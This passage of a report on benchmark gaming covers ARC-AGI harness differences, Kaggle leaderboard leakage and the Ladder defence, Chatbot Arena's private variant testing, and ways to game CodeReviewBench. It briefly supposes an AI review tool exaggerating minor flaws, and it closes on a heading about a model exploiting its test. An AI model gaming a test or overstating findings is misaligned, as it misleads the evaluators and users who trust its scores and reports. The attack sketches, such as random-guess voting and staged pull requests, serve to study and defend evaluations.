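| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by December | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | by December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

### The gap between the two harnesses

The harnesses differ mainly in what they let the model retain. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the provider's harness even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result in the standard one.

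An odd result in the standard harness also suggests that memory affects scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to none but only 17.5% with it set to low. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning writes more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

The gap by itself isn't evidence of gaming. The same model plays the same hidden games in both harnesses, and human players can remember their earlier reasoning too. Gemini 4 Argon, from a different developer, shows an even larger gap. ARC Prize describes nothing in the OpenAI harness that is specific to these games.

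Some harnesses seem to depend on knowing the games. Researchers at Duke University built one while working with three public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public games with a harness in which a model writes each game's rules as a program. They reran games that scored below 80 with another model or setting and kept the better result, so the total is higher than a single attempt would give.

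The gap does matter for how people report scores. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that news outlets widely compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the older model had used the standard harness. In that harness the models differed by 55 points, so 37 of the 92 points in the news comparison came from changing the harness. A developer that encouraged such a comparison would be exaggerating its model's improvement without gaming the test itself. ARC Prize published and labelled both of GPT-6 Astra's scores, so readers can avoid the mistake.

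Neither harness can show whether OpenAI trained on look-alike games, since that training would raise the scores on both. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It could have done so by learning faster than the human testers, who were seeing each game for the first time, or by having practised on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize's recordings show the model inventing a compact shorthand to track objects and rules, which is good evidence that it was working the games out, but they can't show how it learned to do so.

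### Replacing the test every year

ARC-AGI-1 remained a useful test from 2019 to 2024, but its successors lost their usefulness faster. On ARC-AGI-2's fully private set, the winning score in the annual competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) names Yi-Chia Chen as the 2026 winner. Less than six months after ARC-AGI-3's release, a model came close to the maximum score in a provider's harness, although the standard harness still separates the leading models.

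Leakage from commercial servers probably doesn't explain the ARC-AGI-2 result, because ARC Prize doesn't send the fully private set to them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), by another entrant, suggests how offline systems can get such scores. It describes agents built on a freely available Chinese model that write and test programs to solve each puzzle. They scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 competition's public leaderboard and 75.56% on the one for ARC-AGI-3. These results don't rule out similar puzzles in the underlying model's training data, but they show that high scores no longer require access to a leading company's model.

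A new format makes much of a developer's work on gaming the old one useless. A developer with a million synthetic grid puzzles had to start almost from scratch with ARC-AGI-3. General improvements carry over better, so regular replacement should favour honest work. But scores on different versions aren't comparable, and a new version may measure a different ability. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

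Replacement also costs the evaluator money. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize had 486 people make 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, then kept 135. Testers made about nine attempts per session and were paid $115 to $140 for each one, so their basic fees came to roughly $40,000. Building the games must have cost more, since ARC Prize set up its own game studio. By comparison, running GPT-6 Astra through the semi-private games twelve times cost about $358,000 at retail prices, so paying people to check new games is a fairly small part of the expense.

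It's hard to say how much ARC Prize extended ARC-AGI's life by hiding some of the puzzles. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that private benchmarks last longer, but only four of the 60 they studied were private. Even if none of the four had been among the 29 saturated benchmarks, chance alone would produce that result about 6% of the time.

The study's measure of saturation may also count against private benchmarks. It compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the statistical noise in their scores, which is greater on small tests. If those two models score 90% and 85%, the formula gives a 100-item test a saturation index of 0.89 out of 1 (high) and a 10,000-item test an index of 0.32 (moderate). This helps explain why larger tests appeared to last longer in the study, and it puts a set as small as ARC-AGI-2's 120 hidden puzzles at a disadvantage.

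Age predicted saturation better than privacy did. About 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though that difference could be chance too. Akhtar and colleagues listed ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that had held up despite long exposure, but the 2026 results have made that description out of date. The researchers recommend refreshing tests regularly and rotating the hidden items. Timing also matters, because developers can plan around a predictable schedule.

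## Kaggle competitions: how a hidden test set leaks through its scores

Contestants in ARC Prize's annual competition never see the hidden puzzles, but they see scores, which reveal information about the hidden answers. Researchers have studied this kind of leakage mainly on Kaggle, the site that hosts the contest, because Kaggle has run competitions since 2010 and publishes records of the submissions.

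In a typical competition, Kaggle gives everyone the test questions without the answers. It splits the questions at random into a public part and a private part, and doesn't tell competitors which part each question is in. Competitors answer every question and can submit many times. After each submission they see their score on the public part, which sets their place on the public leaderboard. Kaggle reveals the private scores only after the deadline, and those scores decide who wins.

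Suppose the public part has 4,000 yes-or-no questions. If a competitor changes the answer to one of them and resubmits, the public score moves up or down by 0.025 percentage points. Kaggle reports scores to five decimal places, so the competitor can see the change and learn the correct answer. If the score doesn't move, the question is in the private part. This method is much slower than random guessing, because it takes one submission per question and Kaggle limits how often people can submit.

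### Climbing the leaderboard with random guesses

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that doesn't require looking at the questions. The attacker submits k sets of random answers, keeps the sets that scored at least 50%, and builds a final entry that gives each question the answer most of the kept sets gave.

With n public questions, a random set of answers typically scores about 1/(2√n) above or below 50% by chance, which is 0.8 points when n is 4,000. A set that scored 50.6% has a 50.6% chance of being right on any given public question. That advantage over a coin toss is small, but the vote combines many of them.

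The attack gets stronger if the attacker also uses the sets that scored below 50%, by reversing all their answers. A set that scored 49.4% then becomes one that would have scored 50.6%. Random scores are on average about 0.4/√n away from 50%, so each of the k sets is now right on a given question with a probability of about

1/2 + 0.4/√n.

The expected number of correct votes on a question is therefore 0.4k/√n above half. Chance moves that number by about √k/2. Dividing the first by the second gives a lead of 0.8√(k/n) standard deviations, and from the normal curve the majority is right with a probability of about

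1/2 + 0.32√(k/n),

as long as k is much smaller than n. With 4,000 questions and 400 submissions, the final entry scores about 60% on the public leaderboard. On the private part, or on any fresh questions, it scores 50%, because the scores contained no information about those answers.

The gain grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so quadrupling the submissions roughly doubles it. An attacker scores about 55% with 100 submissions and 69% with 1,600. Blum and Hardt's version, which discards the sets that score below 50%, reaches about 57% with 400. They prove that the attack still works if every reported score is off by as much as 1/√n, or 1.6 points here, so rounding scores to five decimal places doesn't stop it.

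### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's remedy is an algorithm called the Ladder. The organiser chooses a step size in advance, say 1 point, and starts with a best score of zero. For each submission, the organiser then does the following:

1. Calculate the score on the hidden questions.
2. If it beats the best score reported so far by more than the step, report it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. It becomes the new best.
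3. Otherwise, report the old best score again.

Random guesses reveal little under this rule. Each new best score is harder to beat, so only six or seven of 400 random sets of guesses would achieve one even with a step of zero, leaving the attacker with that many useful votes instead of 400.

The guarantee also covers cleverer strategies. With a step of η, the organiser can announce at most about 1/η improvements, and competitors learn nothing from the leaderboard except when these came and what the scores were. This limits the number of possible leaderboard histories, and therefore the number of different entries a given strategy could produce. Standard bounds on chance error can then cover all those entries at once. With a well-chosen step, the reported best score is within about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true one, up to a constant factor. This error depends on the number of submissions,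 k, only through its logarithm, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard the error can grow like √(k/n).

The Ladder's protection reduces its precision. Using 100 times as many questions makes a test 10 times as precise if nobody adapts to the scores, but it tightens the Ladder's guarantee less than fivefold. The constants in Blum and Hardt's formula also weaken the guarantee. For 4,000 questions and 400 submissions, the formula guarantees, at 95% confidence, only that the error is at most about 21 points, which is twice the error that the random-guess attack causes on an ordinary leaderboard. Lowering that limit to 5 points would take about 320,000 questions. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the exponent on the number of questions from 1/3 to 0.4 by adding randomness.

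The algorithm performs much better in practice than its guarantee. In Blum and Hardt's simulated attack, its error was no larger than expected from the luckiest of the random guesses. Blum and Hardt also used it to rescore 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the top ten hardly changed. Both experiments used a version that sets the step from the data, at one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the previous best. If those two entries differ on 10% of 4,000 questions, the step is 0.5 points. On a test with 120 questions, it would be 2.9 points, so a developer who had honestly improved a model by 2 points would see no change in score.

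*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a related method for people who need more than the best score so far. An analyst has full access to a training set and sends each query, such as a model's accuracy, to an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares the result on the training set with the result on a hidden holdout set. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they are far apart, the analyst gets the hidden result with random noise added. The method builds on differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics so that no single record affects them much. Thresholdout can answer an enormous number of queries as long as few of them expose overfitting, and *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) explains that the permitted number of uses grows roughly as the square of the holdout's size. An AI evaluator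 could use public items as the training set, but only if they closely resemble the hidden ones, which ARC-AGI-3's public games don't.

### Baidu's 30 accounts

If the organiser runs a separate Ladder for each team, a team with several accounts gets several Ladders. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of questions needed for a given precision then grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

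A well-known case involved ImageNet, an image-recognition contest with a hidden test set and a limit of two submissions a week. ImageNet (2015) reported that a team from the Chinese search company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months, although the limit allowed fewer than 50 in that time. According to the BBC's *Chinese search giant Baidu disqualified from AI test*, Baidu had claimed an error rate of 4.58%, compared with 4.8% for its nearest rival.

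The organisers said choosing the best of many similar entries could give "a small but potentially significant advantage". On 100,000 test images, the best of 200 independent and equally good entries would score about 0.18 points above its true accuracy. Baidu's lead was 0.22 points, and its entries were probably too similar to gain that much from luck alone. But the team could also have used the scores to decide which methods to develop, an effect that is harder to estimate.

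The organisers asked Baidu not to enter for 12 months, and the team apologised for what it called a mistake. The organisers could prove the violation because every submission had gone through their server. Evaluators have no such record of contamination, because it happens on the developer's machines.

### How much overfitting happened

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If competitors had overfitted to the public questions, their public scores would have been higher than their private ones. In the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy, the average difference was mostly within 2 points and about as often negative as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps, but one had split its questions unevenly and the others had very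 small test sets or data from only seven people.

The best entries, which had probably adapted most to the public scores, showed slightly more overfitting. In an insurance contest with 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public questions, the top tenth of entries scored about 1 point higher on the public part than on the private one. A single attacker making that many random submissions to a yes-or-no test of the same size would have gained about 20 points.

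Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, studied ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two benchmarks whose answers were public. Researchers had been tuning models on the same images for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues collected new images, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and every model was less accurate on them, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

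Overfitting probably doesn't explain the drop, because newer models lost less accuracy even though their developers had had more time to adapt to the old images. On ImageNet, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% on the old images to 44.0% on the new ones, while the best model's fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Each extra point on the old images went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones (1.7 on CIFAR-10), and the ranking of the models barely changed.

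The new images were probably just harder. Recht and colleagues had asked paid workers which candidate images showed a given object. When the researchers built a test from the images that workers picked most often, the average score was 2 points higher than on the original test instead of 12 points lower. Anyone who compares scores on old and new items to detect gaming, for example on SWE-bench Pro or ARC-AGI, therefore has to match the items' difficulty very carefully.

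The experiment can't rule out that reuse inflated every model's score by about the same amount. Some researchers may be relying on such equal inflation. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning on the test set as common, and suggests that people consider it fair as long as all the models being compared are treated the same way.

### Why it stayed far below the worst case

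The most important reason on Kaggle is probably that the private score decides who wins, so a competitor who uses 400 submissions to extract public answers gains nothing and may end up with a worse entry. The submissions also came from many teams, each of which saw only its own feedback.

That can't explain the ImageNet result, because researchers published the scores they had tuned for. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who only act on clear improvements over the previous best are effectively following the Ladder's rule themselves. Recht and colleagues add that researchers try only a narrow range of models, and that many of the CIFAR-10 models made the same errors. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) is devoted to this last explanation. Suppose two models each score 80% on 4,000 questions, and on 5% of the questions one is right and the other wrong. Luck then typically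 shifts the difference between their scores by 0.35 points, compared with 0.9 points if their errors were independent. Luck therefore adds less to the winning score when the models are similar.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that overfitting through reuse is harder when each question has many possible answers. ImageNet has 1,000 per question. The same paper found no overfitting of this kind in about 60% of automated tuning runs and some in the rest.

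### Repeated tests of language models

Private AI tests usually get fewer submissions than a Kaggle competition, but they are also much smaller. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 items to protect against adaptive overfitting. The largest accuracy competition they studied had about seven public questions for every submission. By contrast, *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that by 2024 ARC Prize's organisers had given out about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, or 100 scores per task. The scores went to many teams, so no single team could have combined them all, but the organisers acknowledged the risk.

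On a small test, even a few submissions can inflate a score. Suppose two models each solve half of 120 hidden puzzles, and there are 40 puzzles that only one of them solves. A developer submits both models, then 12 random mixtures of their answers, and combines the mixtures by vote as before. The combined answers would score about 5 points higher than either model on those 120 puzzles and no higher on new ones.

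In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) used this kind of attack on stored results from four language-model benchmarks. They studied leaderboards that show a score for each task as well as an overall score. The Ladder works because new records become rare, but with several tasks, a model can be the best under someone's weighting of the tasks without being the best overall. If three models have error rates on mathematics and coding of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10%, each comes first under some weighting. Allouah and Duchi prove that, for a fixed number of tasks, the necessary test size grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of tasks is within a constant factor of that logarithm, the test size has to grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

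In some of their experiments, the attacker saw an entry's overall score only when it set a new record. In others, the attacker saw an entry's task scores only when no earlier entry was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. The table shows how often the final mixture beat all the real models on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Submissions | False winners, task scores shown | False winners, overall score only |
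|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 32,768 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 2,048 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 32,768 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 32,768 | 100% | 61.2% |

None of the mixtures came first on the held-out questions. Requiring each new record to win by more than half a point cut the share of false winners on HELM Capabilities from 56.0% to 8.4% when the attacker saw only overall scores, but the share was still 66.8% when the attacker saw task scores. So the Ladder's margin helps, but publishing task scores weakens it. Users have good reasons to want task scores, though, since a company buying a coding model doesn't care about an average that includes translation.

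Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) provides some evidence from its author's entries in a Kaggle contest for language models. The entry with the best public score, 85.6%, scored 83.2% on the private part of the test. The entry with the best private score, 86.0%, ranked only in the middle of the author's entries on the public part. This was a single contest, and some of the reversal may be noise.

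For most private AI tests, extracting answers through scores is probably not worth a developer's effort, because it takes dozens or hundreds of submissions to gain a few points, and the evaluator can count them. Direct contamination takes far less effort. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some base models (models that have had only their initial training) could reproduce complete questions and reference answers from public benchmarks, and that giving no credit for those items changed the ranking. A submission limit also can't stop a developer from using its own copy of the test, which OpenAI has for most of FrontierMath.

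The reassuring results from Kaggle also don't extend to training on similar tasks. Kaggle provides training data for the same task it tests, and the competition's sponsor wants better performance on that task. A language-model benchmark is usually meant to measure a wider ability, which practice on similar items may not improve much.

AI evaluators could still copy Kaggle's main safeguard by keeping a second set of hidden items, scoring it once, and using that score as the official result. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) goes further and recommends time-limited competitions with a steady supply of new tasks. Either approach needs many more items than most private tests have. If ARC Prize set aside half of a 120-puzzle set for a single final test, luck alone would typically move a score of 50% by more than 6 points.

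## Chatbot Arena and CodeReviewBench: scores taken from real use

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a question, read answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. Real users add new questions all day, and developers can't memorise a question that nobody has asked yet, so the site seems to get the benefits of both secrecy and realism without keeping a secret list. CodeReviewBench, which scores AI code-review tools by whether programmers act on their suggestions, also collects new material every day.

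### How votes become ratings

The Arena began in 2023 as an academic project, and its operators have called themselves LMSYS, LMArena and now Arena. They can't just count wins, because a model could then climb by meeting weak opponents. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot i a positive strength πᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

They then choose the strengths that best fit all the votes. This works even for two chatbots that were never compared directly. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A should beat C at 6 to 1. The Arena reports strengths on a scale like chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 20 points about 53%.

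### Twenty-seven private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that a few large companies had tested many unreleased models under code names. Meta had 27 on the main site in the run-up to its Llama 4 launch, plus 16 on the Arena's leaderboard for models that read images. Google had 10. The researchers identified the owners by asking the models who had made them, so they may have misattributed a few. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies, and they disclosed this.

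The Arena published a score only for the model that a company released. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good variants, and luck in the voting gives each rating an error with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than 20 points too high, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or 46%. The best of 27 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring variant will look, on average, about 20 points better than it is.

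Ten points is a realistic amount of noise. A rating based on n votes has a standard deviation of about 347/√n points if we ignore ties and assume equally strong opponents, which is 10 points after 1,200 votes. The Arena requires at least 1,000 votes.

Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real site. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine in between. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the identical models overlap. They do, and a 17-point gap is ordinary noise, but a company that can test privately and choose which result to publish can keep the higher score.

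The two sides also disagreed about how much a company could gain. Singh and colleagues' paper gives the result of their simulation as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, points out that such numbers depend entirely on how much spread the researchers assume. LMArena's simulation found a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The formula above gives about 14, so LMArena's figure is about right for pure luck at that number of votes.

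LMArena adds that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. If the 27-variant winner keeps its 1,200 original votes and gets 2,000 more, its expected advantage falls from 20 points to 7.5. By then, though, the company has announced its launch and journalists have reported the score.

Variants usually differ in quality too, and LMArena says that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. Suppose the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise is still 10. The highest-scoring of 27 variants will then score about 45 points above the average variant, and about 36 of those points will be real. This fairly answers the charge that private testing only rewards luck. However, "real" here means that the variant wins more votes, so if voters like long answers, private testing helps a company find the model that writes the longest ones.

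The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought the operators' first response missed the main point, that companies could publish the best of dozens of scores and withhold the rest. Readers lose information this way even if the best score isn't inflated by luck, because a company whose first variant scored 1400 is probably better at building chatbots than one that needed 27 attempts to reach that score.

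### Who sees the users' questions

Each time a model competes in the Arena, its developer can usually record the question. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. LMArena countered that open models accounted for 40.9%. The two mostly disagree about what counts as open, because Singh and colleagues separately counted another 29.7% for models with public weights but non-public training data or code.

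A company that tests more variants receives a larger share of the questions. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. The Arena also showed some companies' models more often than others. The highest daily share of contests ranged from 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka to 34% for models from Google and OpenAI. LMArena says it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It had also quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its public code listed only 47 as retired.

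Of the questions that Cohere received from Chatbot Arena in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. A developer who has one month's questions therefore has some of the next month's test, and a good idea of the rest. LMArena has since made exact repeats less useful to developers. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2025 it strengthened a filter that discards most copies of very common questions, which removes about 10% of votes.

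### What the 112% figure measures

Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model to find out how much Arena data helps, varying only the share of training examples that came from the Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 English questions from Arena users, and on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of expert knowledge.

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
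|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate is the share of questions on which OpenAI's GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the copy's answer to that of one small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, an increase of 26.4 percentage points, or 112% in relative terms. No humans voted in this comparison, and the 112% is not a gain in Arena rating.

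LMArena objects on those grounds that the experiment provides no evidence about the Arena itself, which overstates the case a little. ArenaHard rankings correlate at 98.6% with the Arena's, which is why developers use ArenaHard to predict their Arena results. But the correlation may weaken for a model trained specifically on Arena conversations, so real voters might have rated the model lower than GPT-4o did.

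Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting. The scores do show that the training didn't make the model more knowledgeable, but clearer or more useful answers would also be honest improvement, and a multiple-choice test can't detect those. Asking experts to check the ArenaHard answers for accuracy would have better distinguished overfitting from honest improvement. Either way, the gain took little effort. Each copy trained for 1,300 steps on batches of 128 examples, about 166,000 examples in all, and the researchers didn't try to optimise the recipe.

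### The Llama 4 launch

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement credited an "experimental chat version" with a score of 1417 on the Arena (quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*). The version people could download was a different one. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and published more than 2,000 of its contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

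When the operators then tested the downloadable version, it came 32nd, according to a post quoted in TechEdt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. A lucky 20 points would hardly explain such a fall, so most of the difference probably came from the customisation. Meta had broken no explicit rule. The Arena didn't specifically forbid customised models, and Meta had labelled this one experimental, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

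The operators already knew that style affected votes, and LMSYS (2024) had introduced a correction for this in August 2024. For each contest, the statistical model includes the differences between the two answers in length and in their numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. If longer answers win more often whichever chatbot writes them, the model attributes that advantage to length instead of to the chatbot. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emojis and emotional tone to the correction.

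These corrections make the known tricks less effective, but a developer can move on to a feature that nobody measures yet, such as a confident tone or flattery. Correcting for length may also penalise a chatbot for being thorough, since some long answers win because they contain more useful information.

### What the Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked the Arena to publish every private score permanently and to cap the number of variants, for example at three per company at a time. The Arena has done neither. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants of a model privately. The Arena gives them the results and shares conversation data to help them improve their models.

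The Arena has made other rules stricter. Since September 2025 it has labelled a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version. A company that wants a score before a model's full public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. The Arena removes the model if they aren't, which closes the loophole that Meta used. It now keeps a public list of retired models and gives less weight to contests involving models that appear often.

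These rules deal with luck and with swapping one model for another, but they don't stop a company from releasing the crowd-pleasing version to everyone. The score would then accurately describe a real product, though it would still be little evidence of whether the product's answers were correct. *Why machines will still not rule the world* concludes that such leaderboards measure how well answers persuade typical users, rather than how well a model performs in long, consequential tasks.

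### Scoring tools by what programmers do

Programmers usually propose a change to a shared program as a pull request, which colleagues can review before it goes in. AI review tools comment on pull requests automatically. No test can show whether a comment was worth making, so *CodeReviewBench* treats a suggestion as useful if the programmer then acts on it.

Every day the benchmark searches GitHub for public pull requests with comments from any of 25 review tools, and samples up to 500 per tool. It scores only those that programmers merged into the program. An AI judge, GPT-5 Nano, makes one list of the tool's suggestions and another of the problems the programmer fixed afterwards, then matches the two. By November 2026 it had judged more than 500,000 pull requests.

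Suppose a tool makes five suggestions, the programmer then fixes four problems, and three of the fixes match suggestions. The tool's precision is 3/5, or 60%, and its recall is 3/4, or 75%. The default score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, here 67%. Commenting on everything leads to low precision, while rarely commenting leads to low recall. In the spring of 2026, a tool called Cubic led with an F1 of 57.6%.

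More than half of the pull requests show no human activity after the review, so nobody can tell whether the programmer rejected the advice or never read it. The default filters remove these, along with pull requests opened by bots, and keep at most 50 from each combination of author, project and tool. This leaves about 41% of the data.

### Five ways to game it

*CodeReviewBench* mainly argues that making a better tool should be easier than changing how thousands of programmers behave, but it also lists five ways a vendor might cheat.

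A vendor could deploy its tool mainly where programmers accept everything, such as one-person projects. The cap of 50 limits this, and the rankings stay similar under stricter filters that require several contributors or a human reviewer. To check whether scores depend on the projects a tool happens to serve, the benchmark statistically adjusts for nine factors, including the size of the change and the programming language. The adjusted ranking correlates at 0.86 with the unadjusted one.

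The second method is to write suggestions that the AI judge will easily match with later fixes. To guard against this, the benchmark compares its judge with two other AI judges and with human experts. Those checks would probably catch a crude trick, but a vendor could exploit a weakness that all three AI judges share.

The third way to game the score is to flood programmers with trivial suggestions. According to *CodeReviewBench*, this lowers precision because programmers ignore trivia. But they may accept a suggestion to rename a variable, since that takes seconds, and an accepted renaming counts as much as catching a serious bug. The judge is told to skip changes that affect only formatting, which removes the easiest cases.

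A vendor could also create projects that use a competitor's tool and ignore its advice. CodeReviewBench answers that the cap limits each project's influence and that a noticeable effect would take many accounts. This seems too optimistic for smaller tools. If a tool has 2,000 scored pull requests and an average precision of 60%, adding 182 staged pull requests in which nobody follows the advice lowers the average to 1,200/2,182, or about 55%. At 50 per project, that takes four projects, which one person could own. The attacker would have to make some unrelated change after each review to get past the activity filter.

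The same trick can raise a vendor's own score. If an accomplice accepts every suggestion, 286 staged pull requests in six projects raise the precision from 60% to 65%. By comparison, five publicly announced product updates coincided with F1 gains of 3.8 to 6.1 points. So for a small tool, a few hundred staged pull requests might raise the score as much as a major release. Four of the 12 tools in one of the benchmark's analyses had fewer than 3,000 scored pull requests. A tool with 20,000 would need ten times as many fakes, so the argument about cost is much stronger there.

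Requiring several contributors per project would make staging harder, but that filter is optional. The best deterrent may be that everything happens in public. Anyone could notice six new projects where a programmer accepts every suggestion from one tool, and a vendor caught staging them would lose the trust of the programmers it sells to.

The last method on the list is to improve a tool temporarily while the benchmark measures it. Continuous measurement makes this pointless, because the vendor would have to keep the improvement in place.

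### Stable rankings and the limit that remains

The rankings don't depend much on which days or judges the benchmark uses. Across 1,000 random splits of the days into two halves, the rankings from the two halves had a median correlation of 0.88. Splitting the period into an earlier and a later half gave a correlation of 0.80. Across six sets of filters, from lenient to strict, the correlation never fell below 0.78. Three judges from different companies agreed closely on which suggestions matched a fix (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A typical F1 score has a standard error of about half a point, and 40 of 66 pairs of tools had confidence intervals that didn't overlap.

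A stable score can still measure the wrong thing, so experts also assessed 150 comments without knowing how the programmers had responded. They judged that 61% identified real problems. That figure includes 55 comments they had rated only partly accurate because a later change had already fixed the problem. The share of each tool's comments that identified real problems had a correlation of 0.69 with the tool's precision on the benchmark. With only 11 tools, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.9.

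The benchmark's makers also compared it with a fixed set of 50 pull requests in which experts had listed the problems. Precision rankings again correlated at 0.69, but F1 rankings had almost no correlation (−0.05). The makers expected some disagreement, because programmers fix what matters to them while experts list everything. Still, F1 is the default score, so the number most readers see first has less support than precision does. Vendors can also report results selectively, since ten of the 15 ranked tools make the top five on at least one of five measures.

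The people who built CodeReviewBench have a commercial interest in its results. Most work for Martian, which runs the benchmark, and two work for companies whose review tools it ranks. They have published the code and a sample of the data, so outsiders can check some of the results.

*CodeReviewBench* acknowledges that a programmer may follow advice that wasn't valuable, and that no measure based on behaviour can fully detect this. The paper says its human study "bounds" this gap at a correlation of 0.69, but a correlation across 11 tools can't put a limit on the gap, particularly if vendors start to optimise for the score.

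### Votes and actions

Approval was easy to win on the Arena because visitors can vote after a quick look, often can't check the facts, and suffer no consequences if they choose the wrong answer. With a little fine-tuning, a developer can adjust the length, layout and tone of the answers they see. Surge AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It has a commercial interest in showing that casual voters are unreliable, but its examples include voters preferring an answer containing an invented quotation from *The Wizard of Oz*.

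A programmer who acts on a suggestion has to change the code and live with the result. Programmers also know their own projects, and a bad suggestion may cause a test to fail, so few would rewrite a function because of emojis. Acting on advice is therefore probably a better proxy for quality than voting, although nobody has compared the two on the same task. A tool could still exaggerate, for instance by calling a minor flaw a critical security risk, and cautious programmers might make the change to be safe.

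The Arena moved in the same direction in June 2026, when it launched a leaderboard for AI agents that uses signals from real sessions, such as whether people download the files an agent makes or ask it to try again. These signals can also be misleading. One originally measured whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so an agent that made no mistakes got no credit. The Arena changed the formula in September. CodeReviewBench has a similar problem because it counts good advice as wrong when a programmer postpones acting on it.

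AI agents may also make programmers' actions less informative. CodeReviewBench excludes pull requests opened by bot accounts, but it probably can't detect an agent working under a programmer's own account. If that agent applies every suggestion automatically, accepting advice takes as little effort as clicking to vote. The benchmark could partly correct for this by checking whether each change is still in the program a few months later.

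## METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol: a model that exploits the test itself

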